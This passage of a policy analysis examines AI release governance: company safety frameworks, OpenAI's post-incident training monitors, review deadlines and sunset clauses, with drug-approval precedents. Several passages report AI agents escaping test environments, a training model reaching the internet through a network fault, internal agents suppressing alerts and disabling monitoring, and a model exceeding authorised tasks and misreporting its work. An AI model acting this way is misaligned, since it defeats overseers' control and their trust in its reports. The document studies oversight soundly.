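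The argument has some force, since a company with a tenth of the market would not make the rest any safer by stopping for a year. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in exactly that case, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, also told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

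Anthropic has since slowed down without any such pledge. It delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay counts in favour of Anthropic's current managers, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under other managers or in a worse year, which are the situations a rule is meant to cover.

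In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, which lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. AiNews noted that OpenAI's safeguards must also stay stronger than the industry norm. Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. The previous framework had barred any release above "medium" risk.

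OpenAI's reason is that a release adds less harm if a similar model is already available. If a rival's model already enables 80 percent of the harm that an unsafe OpenAI model would do, the release adds only the other 20 percent. The 99:1 ratio in the earlier example then falls to about 20:1, and the acceptable chance that the model is unsafe rises from 1 percent to almost 5 percent.

This works fairly well for misuse, because a criminal needs only one capable model, but badly for accidents. If a rival's agents escape from a test environment, OpenAI's agents are no less likely to escape too, and the damage adds up. The clause also lets a careless rival lower OpenAI's standard, because OpenAI only has to stay above that rival. A third company with a similar clause could then point to OpenAI to justify lowering its own standard.

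If every developer faced the same standard, neither company would need an exception for rivals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like this around the start of December 2026. Under their plan, companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models crossed an agreed limit on capability. InfoCom points out that they didn't specify who would enforce the limits. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI published.

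The law may also encourage companies to keep their strictest promises out of the binding document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this framework, while OpenAI imposes no fine on itself for breaking its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version". For example, it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, and in it OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework has third parties test models and safeguards. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. Both descriptions can be true, in which case OpenAI can most easily drop the practices that go beyond the law.

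A court may soon decide what a company owes the public when it breaks its own rules. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to restrain it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is relying on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If California wins, breaking a safety promise will become more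 expensive, though companies may respond by promising less.

### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework contained no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared on 1 September that Astra had reached it. OpenAI was therefore deciding on safeguards for a particular model while preparing to release it, which a framework is supposed to prevent by setting the standard in advance.

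OpenAI does not appear to have issued the rewritten framework by early December, but it has changed its practices, mostly to control training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that give its stronger models access to tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff on call can therefore stop a training run, a power the 2025 framework did not assign to anyone in particular, and stopping is now the default. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

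On 28 September, OpenAI went further and wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By 18 November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews extend the sign-off to the stages at which the Hugging Face attack began. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That could mean that minor decisions don't need the group, but it could also mean that the staff running a project decide which of their decisions the group sees.

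The new controls have had at least one real test, on 20 September, when a model in training used a network fault to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. But California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in use inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

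### Releases that companies held back

Public cases of a company holding back a finished model are rare. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared people would misuse it, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 Altman delayed a model whose weights anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests. OpenAI released it the next month.

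GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model that OpenAI had rated Critical, is the most important case so far. OpenAI planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes went beyond the task that a user had authorised, and it did not always report truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back until it had more time to meet its standards, so a later version may still come out.

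Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press but may not have made it. Under the framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he designated, unless the Safety and Security Committee intervened. Kolter's two formal requests can't include this model, because he testified about them months earlier. Without knowing who decided, outsiders can't tell whether a constraint worked or executives used their discretion well.

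The reasons for the delay suggest that OpenAI used its discretion. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework mainly measure what a model can do, such as finding unknown security flaws, whereas Jain's complaints were about how this model behaved. OpenAI probably held the model to a standard outside its published thresholds. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a flawed product even at some loss to itself, but much weaker evidence that it would delay a model that pleased its users and endangered everyone else, because the company's interests would then diverge from the public's.

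### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord meant to strengthen these internal arrangements without a law. The companies promised to maintain internal controls over safety, engage an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. In principle this combination could help, because an auditor who reports to directors gives them a source of information that the chief executive does not control, which Kolter's committee seems to lack.

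The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company could satisfy much of it without changing anything. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, and Anthropic had promised more than two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI has taken the clearest step since. In November it presented its agreements with four outside assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, though the agreements give the assessors less access than employees have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. The blogger thezvi thought nobody had forced it, and found it more telling that OpenAI cited the accord but left out Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. The assessors are studying specific questions about individual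 models, whereas an auditor of internal controls would check, among other things, whether the executives who approved a release had followed the company's procedure and told the board what they knew.

The accord may still gain some legal force indirectly. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading. A company that signed the accord, publicized its signature and then never hired an auditor could face the same claim, even if the accord itself is not legally binding.

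## What happens when a safety review has a deadline?

A company that approves its own models can release them as soon as its executives are satisfied, but it may have to wait when somebody outside the company reviews them. Without a deadline, an official who is unsure about a model can leave it on hold for months without refusing it, so the developer has no decision to challenge. A deadline prevents that, but it may force the official to decide before the tests are complete.

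### The parts of a deadline

Whoever sets a 30-day limit on a safety review also has to decide when the clock starts, what stops it, who may extend it, and whether the product is released or stays on hold by default if time runs out.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency has ordered a "clinical hold". It may begin earlier if the agency agrees. Nobody can extend the 30 days, but the FDA can get more time by ordering a hold if the application contains too little information to judge the risks. After a hold, the default reverses. The FDA is supposed to answer the company's response within 30 days, but the trial can't go ahead until the agency lifts the hold, however long that takes.

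If a review deadline keeps running while the reviewer waits for information, a slow answer uses up the reviewer's time. An AI developer facing a 30-day review could take ten days to answer a question about its training data and leave the reviewer only 20. In American merger reviews, a slow answer instead delays the companies' own merger. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If the reviewing agency asks for more information, they must supply it and then normally wait another 30 days.

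A developer could also start the review period too early by submitting an unfinished model. It could then keep training the model while officials tested a version that nobody would use. The FDA has some protection against this in drug approvals because it can refuse to accept an incomplete application.

### An invented 60-day review

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. A full set of tests takes 60 days and always finds the flaw if there is one, and the flaw is equally likely to turn up on any of those days. If the reviewer has found nothing after *t* days, the chance that the model is flawed is

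0.1 × (1 − *t*/60) / (1 − 0.1 × *t*/60).

This comes to about 7.8 percent after 14 days, 5.3 percent after 30 and zero after 60. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models, 100 of them flawed, under each default rule at three possible deadlines.

| Deadline | Flawed models found in time | Chance that a model with a clean review is flawed | Default is release | Default is hold until testing ends |
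|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 23 | 7.8% | 77 flawed models get out | 900 safe models wait 46 more days |
| 30 days | 50 | 5.3% | 50 flawed models get out | 900 safe models wait 30 more days |
| 60 days | 100 | 0% | No flawed model gets out | Nobody waits longer |

The last column applies only if the reviewer keeps working after the deadline. A reviewer who moves on to the next model could leave the 900 safe models on hold indefinitely. The release column applies only if the reviewer doesn't object merely because the tests are unfinished. If the law allowed that objection, a cautious official could object to every model on the last day, and the release default would make little difference.

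If a developer took ten days to answer a question and the 30-day deadline were not extended, the risk remaining at the deadline would rise from 5.3 to 6.9 percent.

In the earlier example, the public wanted a model released only if its chance of being unsafe was below 1 percent, while the company would accept about 9 percent. If the review found no problems, this model would meet the company's standard on day 6 and the public's on day 55. But those thresholds came from a choice between releasing a model and blocking it permanently. Here the reviewer can also hold the model and keep testing it for another day.

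One day of testing finds a flaw in about one model in 600 at the start and one in 540 at the end, because there are fewer places left to check. So if each day of delay costs the same and the first day of testing is worth that cost, every later day is worth it too. On these assumptions, the reviewer should either test for the full 60 days or not test at all, and a deadline of 14 or 30 days is never the best choice. A short deadline makes more sense if the tests find most flaws early. That may well be true of real tests, but someone would have to measure it.

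### Drugs approved just before their deadlines

The FDA accepted deadlines for drug approvals under a 1992 law that also let it charge drug companies fees. It promised to act on most ordinary applications within 12 months, later cut to ten, and on most priority ones within six. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. But the agency has a strong reason to meet its targets, because Congress must periodically renew its power to collect the fees.

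Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) asked in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* whether this pressure had affected the FDA's judgement. They divided roughly 300 new drugs that the agency had approved under the deadlines into those approved in the two months before a deadline and those approved at any other time, then compared what happened once patients were taking them.

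Approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with the other drugs, those approved in these weeks had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own analysis did not support the finding. The three researchers corrected their data and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The original ratios are therefore unreliable estimates of the size of the effect, and later studies are better evidence that it exists.

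In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, studied 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to their deadlines had nearly twice the rate of later safety events.

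None of this proves that reviewers rushed. A difficult drug takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it might have caused more harm however carefully the FDA had examined it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, 2021) offers some evidence against this explanation. Regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the end of a month and before major holidays, and patients later reported more harm from those drugs. There is no obvious reason for difficult drugs to be ready in December rather than January, but officials may want to finish pending work before the holidays.

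The drug studies suggest that a deadline could lower the quality of an AI safety review even when the model stays on hold after the deadline passes. They provide little evidence of how much worse a 30-day review would be than a 60-day one, because the FDA's deadlines are much longer and its tests are better established.

### How the American window became 30 days

Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model. The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 allowed up to 90. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR also says some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Companies argued that a longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

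The Standard's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* called the 30 days a compromise. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed it but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. These accounts mention product schedules and the race with China, but not how long the government's tests take. If the tests took 60 days, as in the invented example, the government could have finished them within the draft's 90 days but would get through only half of them in the signed order's 30.

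Shortening the window did not satisfy everyone who had opposed the draft. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was nearly the same. He also noted that fears remained that the voluntary scheme would become mandatory.

In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the planned release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may get the model later than the partners do, so officials could have more than 30 days to find a problem before everyone can use it. They could also have much less time, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. A developer could offer two days of access and still be within the order's terms.

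The order leaves most of the review period's timing undefined. It doesn't specify whether the period can begin before the NSA director has decided that a model qualifies, or whether it restarts if the developer retrains the model halfway through. Nobody has express authority to extend the period, although officials can still ask for more time. They don't have to reach a decision by the end of it, and since participation is voluntary, the developer can presumably release the model if they don't. De Mooy argues that the government's involvement in the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer exposed these gaps.

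### The August framework

Officials could have settled these points while designing the voluntary scheme, which was due by 1 August 2026. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework, so observers had expected to see the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified.

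Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether anyone had finalised the framework, despite the claim that it was complete. According to the article, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the "current draft".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the organisation wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. Allen also claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That goes further than the order's text, which gives officials no power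 to block a release, though a company might hesitate to ignore their wishes.

The government refused to hand over the key documents on 30 October, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had to supply an index of what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known website Bot Mutiny, summarises the index, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. So a text existed by the deadline, though officials may have changed it afterwards.

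Another 28 of the records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them.

The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption that applies only to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark to Axios in August, unless the official was speaking generally or somebody classified the document later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

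Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. None of these accounts reveals whether it also defines when the 30 days start, allows extensions or specifies what happens at the end. The seven-page framework has room for those terms, and participating companies may know them. But a hospital or bank waiting for a model can't plan around a deadline without knowing its terms, and Congress can't tell whether officials have missed it. The companies could complain privately, but they may not want to annoy the officials who will examine their next model.

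### Should a model come out when the time runs out?

De Mooy wants reviews of frontier models to have a maximum length, with release as the default when it expires. To restrict a model after that, officials would have to name the legal authority they were using and give their reasons. If a model is held until it is approved, an official who fears blame for a disaster can block its release by doing nothing. With a deadline, that official would have to make an objection that the developer can read and dispute.

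De Mooy would also limit reviewers to a fixed list of outcomes. They could clear the model with or without conditions, allow limited use, restrict it under a named law, or order a "bounded delay pending additional evidence". Such a delay is effectively an extension, so it would need its own time limit and perhaps a rule against ordering it twice. Otherwise, officials could use it to hold back any model that would be released by default at the deadline.

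The history of drug approval supports having some kind of deadline. Before 1992, the FDA often took two years or more to approve a new drug, and patients who might have benefited had to wait. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster approvals under the 1992 law and its first renewal saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took no more than about 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on the market. The law also charged drug companies fees that paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines don't account for all of the increase in speed.

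The choice of default matters more when reviewers are scarce. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Suppose ten models arrive together at an agency with two testing teams, and each model takes one team 60 days. If every model must be fully tested, the last two come out after 300 days, even if all ten are safe. If models are released by default after 30 days, two get half a test and the other eight get none. More staff would help under either rule, but a legislature that doesn't provide them is choosing between long delays and little or no testing.

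The tests may also take longer as models do more on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks), told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. A reviewer has to check every step. If an agent works for days, a 30-day review could leave time for only a few complete runs.

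Two proposals from autumn 2026 take opposite positions on what should happen by default when a safety review is unfinished. One, Anthropic's draft federal bill, would allow a release unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to halt it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could seek a halt only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. As a developer, Anthropic would benefit from this rule. An official with half-finished tests would struggle to prove such a risk to a judge, so the model would be released in most doubtful cases.

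Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for audits before release has the opposite default. A model would stay on hold until it passed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). The law firm's summary mentions no deadline for the auditor, so the auditor could delay a safe model indefinitely unless Congress added a time limit or let the developer go to someone else.

The drug-trial rule is an imperfect precedent for automatic release because a trial is much easier to stop than the public launch of an AI model. An early trial usually involves a few dozen people, an ethics board has to approve it, and the FDA can halt it at any time. A popular model may reach millions of people within days, and if the developer publishes its weights, nobody can recall every copy. The harm from a mistaken automatic approval is therefore likely to be larger for a model than for a trial,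 and harder to undo.

Release to a small group of trusted partners, which follows the 30-day window under the executive order, is closer to a drug trial. Letting this release go ahead if the review is unfinished at the deadline is fairly easy to defend, provided the partners can keep the model secure and officials can still ask the developer to withdraw it. General release could have a second deadline with the opposite default, so that the model stayed with the partners until a reviewer had finished the tests. The order contains no such second stage, so Congress would have to provide one.

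The second deadline would still need a limit on extensions, or a slow reviewer could keep a safe model from the public indefinitely. A rule could let the reviewer extend the review once, for 30 days, after naming the unfinished test in writing. In the invented example, extending the 30-day review once would let the reviewer find the other 50 flawed models but would delay the 900 safe ones by a month. The agency could publish how many extensions it used each year. If it extended every review, Congress would know that the real deadline was 60 days and could accept that or pay for more testers.

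## What does a sunset clause do to the power to approve?

A sunset clause limits how long an official has the power to review models, unlike a review deadline, which limits how long the official can spend on one model. Sunset clauses appeal to legislators who can't agree on whether the power should exist.

### Three things that can expire

Suppose Congress created a regulator whose approval was required before a frontier model could be released. A sunset clause could end the regulator's authority to approve or block models. The clause could instead end one of the regulator's rules, such as the amount of computation above which a model needs approval. Or it could end the approval of a particular model after a year, so that the developer would have to apply again.

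Developers and officials start to behave differently before any of these dates arrives. If the regulator's authority ends in June, a developer that expects a refusal in May has reason to wait until July. Officials have to think about the legislators who will vote on renewal. Developers whose models were rejected will complain to those legislators, while nobody yet knows which of the approved models are dangerous. An approaching vote therefore probably makes officials more lenient, unless there has just been a disaster.

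An expiring rule mainly affects planning. A company is unlikely to build an expensive monitoring system for a rule with six months left, and it may schedule a training run before or after the expiry date, whichever suits it. But the regulator has to review the rule, which is useful for a computation threshold because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If officials don't finish the new threshold in time, the law may cover no models.

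When a permission expires, the developer has to produce evidence to keep selling its model. So an official can approve a doubtful model for six months and later stop its sale without having to prove harm. This works less well once many customers depend on the model, because the official would have to cut them off. It also doesn't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

The law also has to settle what happens to a regulator's earlier decisions when its authority ends. If the regulator blocked a model in May and the block ended with the regulator's authority in June, the developer could release a model that officials had just found dangerous.

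### The case for an expiry date

A legislature must pass a new law to end a permanent law or to extend a temporary one past its expiry date. Gersen (2007) argued in *Temporary Legislation* that this is the only formal difference between the two, but that it matters a great deal because passing any law is hard.

His main argument for temporary laws is that an expiry date gives legislators a fixed occasion to use what they have learned, which helps most when their first decision was likely to be wrong. He thought this particularly useful for newly recognised risks, since legislators who act soon after a shock may misjudge the danger. His case study was the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress gave parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date and renewed most of them in March 2006, though the renewal alone doesn't show whether Congress had judged them well or had merely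 got used to them. The argument suits AI because a comprehensive law may well have to wait for a major incident and would then pass in a hurry.

A much older argument is that expiry forces a public vote. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit by arguing that it would make Congress debate the army regularly in front of the voters. Gersen found this plausible but unproven. A later Congress could repeal a plainly harmful power anyway, and legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law. But Congress has sometimes let a power expire. In 1999 it let the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, lapse after both parties had tired of the investigations.

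Elbridge Gerry, a member of the First Congress, pointed out that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber can block a repeal. In the earlier example of bureaucratic drift, an official could allow a 5 percent chance that a released model is unsafe, although the House wanted at most 1 percent, because the president would veto a tighter law. With a sunset clause, the House could refuse to renew the law until the Senate and the president agreed to tighten it.

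But the House would have to prefer no regulator to one that allowed 5 percent. If the law lapsed, the companies would decide for themselves, and the company in the earlier example accepted about 9 percent. A House that wanted 1 percent would therefore probably renew the law as it stood, and the official would know this. A sunset clause gives legislators more control over an official when they could accept the result of a lapse.

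In *Delegation and Time* (2020), Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker argued that agencies use broad powers granted decades ago for purposes Congress didn't foresee at the time, and that Congress should go back to renewing such laws regularly. President Biden used such a power in 2023 when he required AI developers to report test results under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. But that law already has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it dozens of times. Regular renewal evidently doesn't ensure that legislators consider each new use of an old power.

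Finally, an expiry date may win over people who would oppose a permanent law. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg, Jonathan Masur and Richard McAdams studied a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois. A trial like this lets bar owners who expect a ban to ruin them find out whether it does. The scholars also identified drawbacks, including paying to switch twice if the law ends and lower-quality law, presumably because legislators take less care over something that won't last.

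### The case against

Expiry dates lead to repeated lobbying. Suppose a law saves a developer $10 million a year, and the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A permanent law is then worth $100 million to the developer, and a three-year law about $27 million. The developer would spend less to get the three-year law but would have to lobby for it again every three years. If Congress always renewed it, the whole series of three-year laws would also be worth $100 million. Gersen noted that legislators might gain more from a series of short deals than from a single long one. A large company can afford to lobby every three years, but a small campaign group that raised enough money for the first vote may not be able to raise enough for the third.

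Kysar (2011) went further in *Lasting legislation*, arguing that laws with sunset provisions lack the benefits their supporters claim and also damage the political process. Much of her argument concerns budgets and taxes, where legislators use expiry dates to make a law look cheaper than it is. Legislators would have less reason to do this with an AI testing law, though the objection about lobbying still applies.

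Staff may also leave as the date approaches. A skilled tester who could work for a developer has reason to hesitate before taking a government job that may end in three years. If the best testers leave during the last year, the regulator's reviews will get worse even if Congress then renews its authority.

Legislators may also fail to renew a power that most of them want to keep. Suppose each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, independently of the others. The authority's chance of surviving three renewals is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about half. Shorter terms reduce its chance of lasting a given number of years because they require more renewals. An authority with seven-year terms needs two renewals to last 21 years, which gives it a 64 percent chance. With three-year terms it needs six, and its chance falls to 26 percent. Real renewals aren't independent, because a programme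 that survives its first vote has usually gained some allies, so these figures may understate its chances in later votes.

Whether such a lapse is a loss depends on whether the law deserved to survive. Let *g* be the probability that the law is worth keeping, *L* the cost of losing a good law and *K* the cost of keeping a bad one. If Congress is deadlocked, a permanent law stays in force at an expected cost of (1 − *g*)*K*, and a temporary law ends at an expected cost of *gL*. Expiry is the better default when

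*gL* < (1 − *g*)*K*.

For a law with a 70 percent chance of being good, this means that the harm from keeping a bad law (*K*) would have to be more than 2.3 times the harm from losing a good one (*L*). People who mainly fear an unsafe release will think *L* is enormous and want the regulator's power to be permanent, while those who mainly fear that officials will block safe models, or use the power to favour certain companies, will think *K* is larger.

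### State agencies and drug fees

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years some three dozen American states had one. Under these laws, an agency closed on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. The laws soon fell out of favour. According to Gersen, the reviews made a lot of work for agencies and legislative committees, and the benefits seemed uncertain or small. He quotes Guido Calabresi's judgement from 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which would probably have gone anyway. He also cites a 1984 study of Tennessee by William Lyons and Patricia Freeman, who argued that legislators there did review agencies more often. The two findings are compatible, because the laws led legislators to review agencies but seldom to close one.

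In 2017, the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, nearly expired, though hardly anyone wanted it to. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up the bill to extend it because he wanted the legislature to pass another bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open, and the legislature extended it without passing the bathroom bill. A power to approve AI models would be at least as tempting to use as leverage, since a lapse would do visible harm.

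The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees has expired and been renewed every five years since 1992. The FDA's authority to approve drugs has no end date, but without the fees the agency would lose many of its reviewers. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry over review times, meetings and other commitments, then send the resulting package to Congress. Patient groups and the public also comment, but they don't pay the fees. Congress can change the package, but it has to act before the money runs out.

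The renewals have brought both stricter and looser regulation. In 1997 Congress used the renewal to confirm that a single good trial with supporting evidence could be enough for approval. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to cause heart attacks, it gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. In 2022 the renewal passed on the last possible day, after the FDA's commissioner had warned that staff might receive layoff notices. Congress left out most of the proposed reforms to get it through, then passed some of them three months later. The current fees expire at the end of September 2027. An AI testing centre that depended on developers' fees could expect similar negotiations with the companies it tests.

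### What happened when Section 702 expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. It expired on 12 June 2026, the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed the deadline to renew it, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

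The expiry date had produced the debate Hamilton would have hoped for. Agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with foreigners, and legislators from both parties wanted officials to get a warrant before searching for them. After a five-year renewal failed in April, Congress extended the law by 10 days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. It then extended the law again by about six weeks.

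The talks then ended over an unrelated dispute about Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. The senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee told CNN that the parties had been "on the cusp" of another extension until then (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026). The House voted down a short extension by 218 to 198 on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next night. A related authority to target Americans abroad lapsed with it (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

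Collection continued after the law lapsed because a special court approves the programme each year, and the statute lets an approval run its full term even if the underlying law has ended. The current approval lasts until March 2027, and a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who had since become intelligence director, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. He was asking Congress to renew the law, so he had every reason to describe the damage as serious if he could.

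The court's permission remained in force after the law behind it expired. This prevented a sudden gap in intelligence but removed the pressure that an expiry date is supposed to create. More than five months after the lapse, Congress had still not renewed the law. Senator Mark Warner said it could be renewed in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reported that more than two dozen groups objected because legislators would vote on the whole package without a separate vote on warrants. Such a renewal would meet the deadline without the public deliberation that was the reason for setting it.

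A law on AI approvals could include a similar grace period. When the regulator's authority lapsed, it would lose the power to impose new blocks, but existing ones could continue for, say, nine months. This would give Congress time to resolve a deadlock without leaving known dangers unrestricted. But new models would still arrive every few weeks, and nobody would have authority over them.

Congress has also repeatedly renewed some powers for very short periods. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. According to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, the autumn's temporary funding bill moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Renewals of about ten weeks make it very hard for companies to plan around the protection.

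### Drug approvals that do not expire

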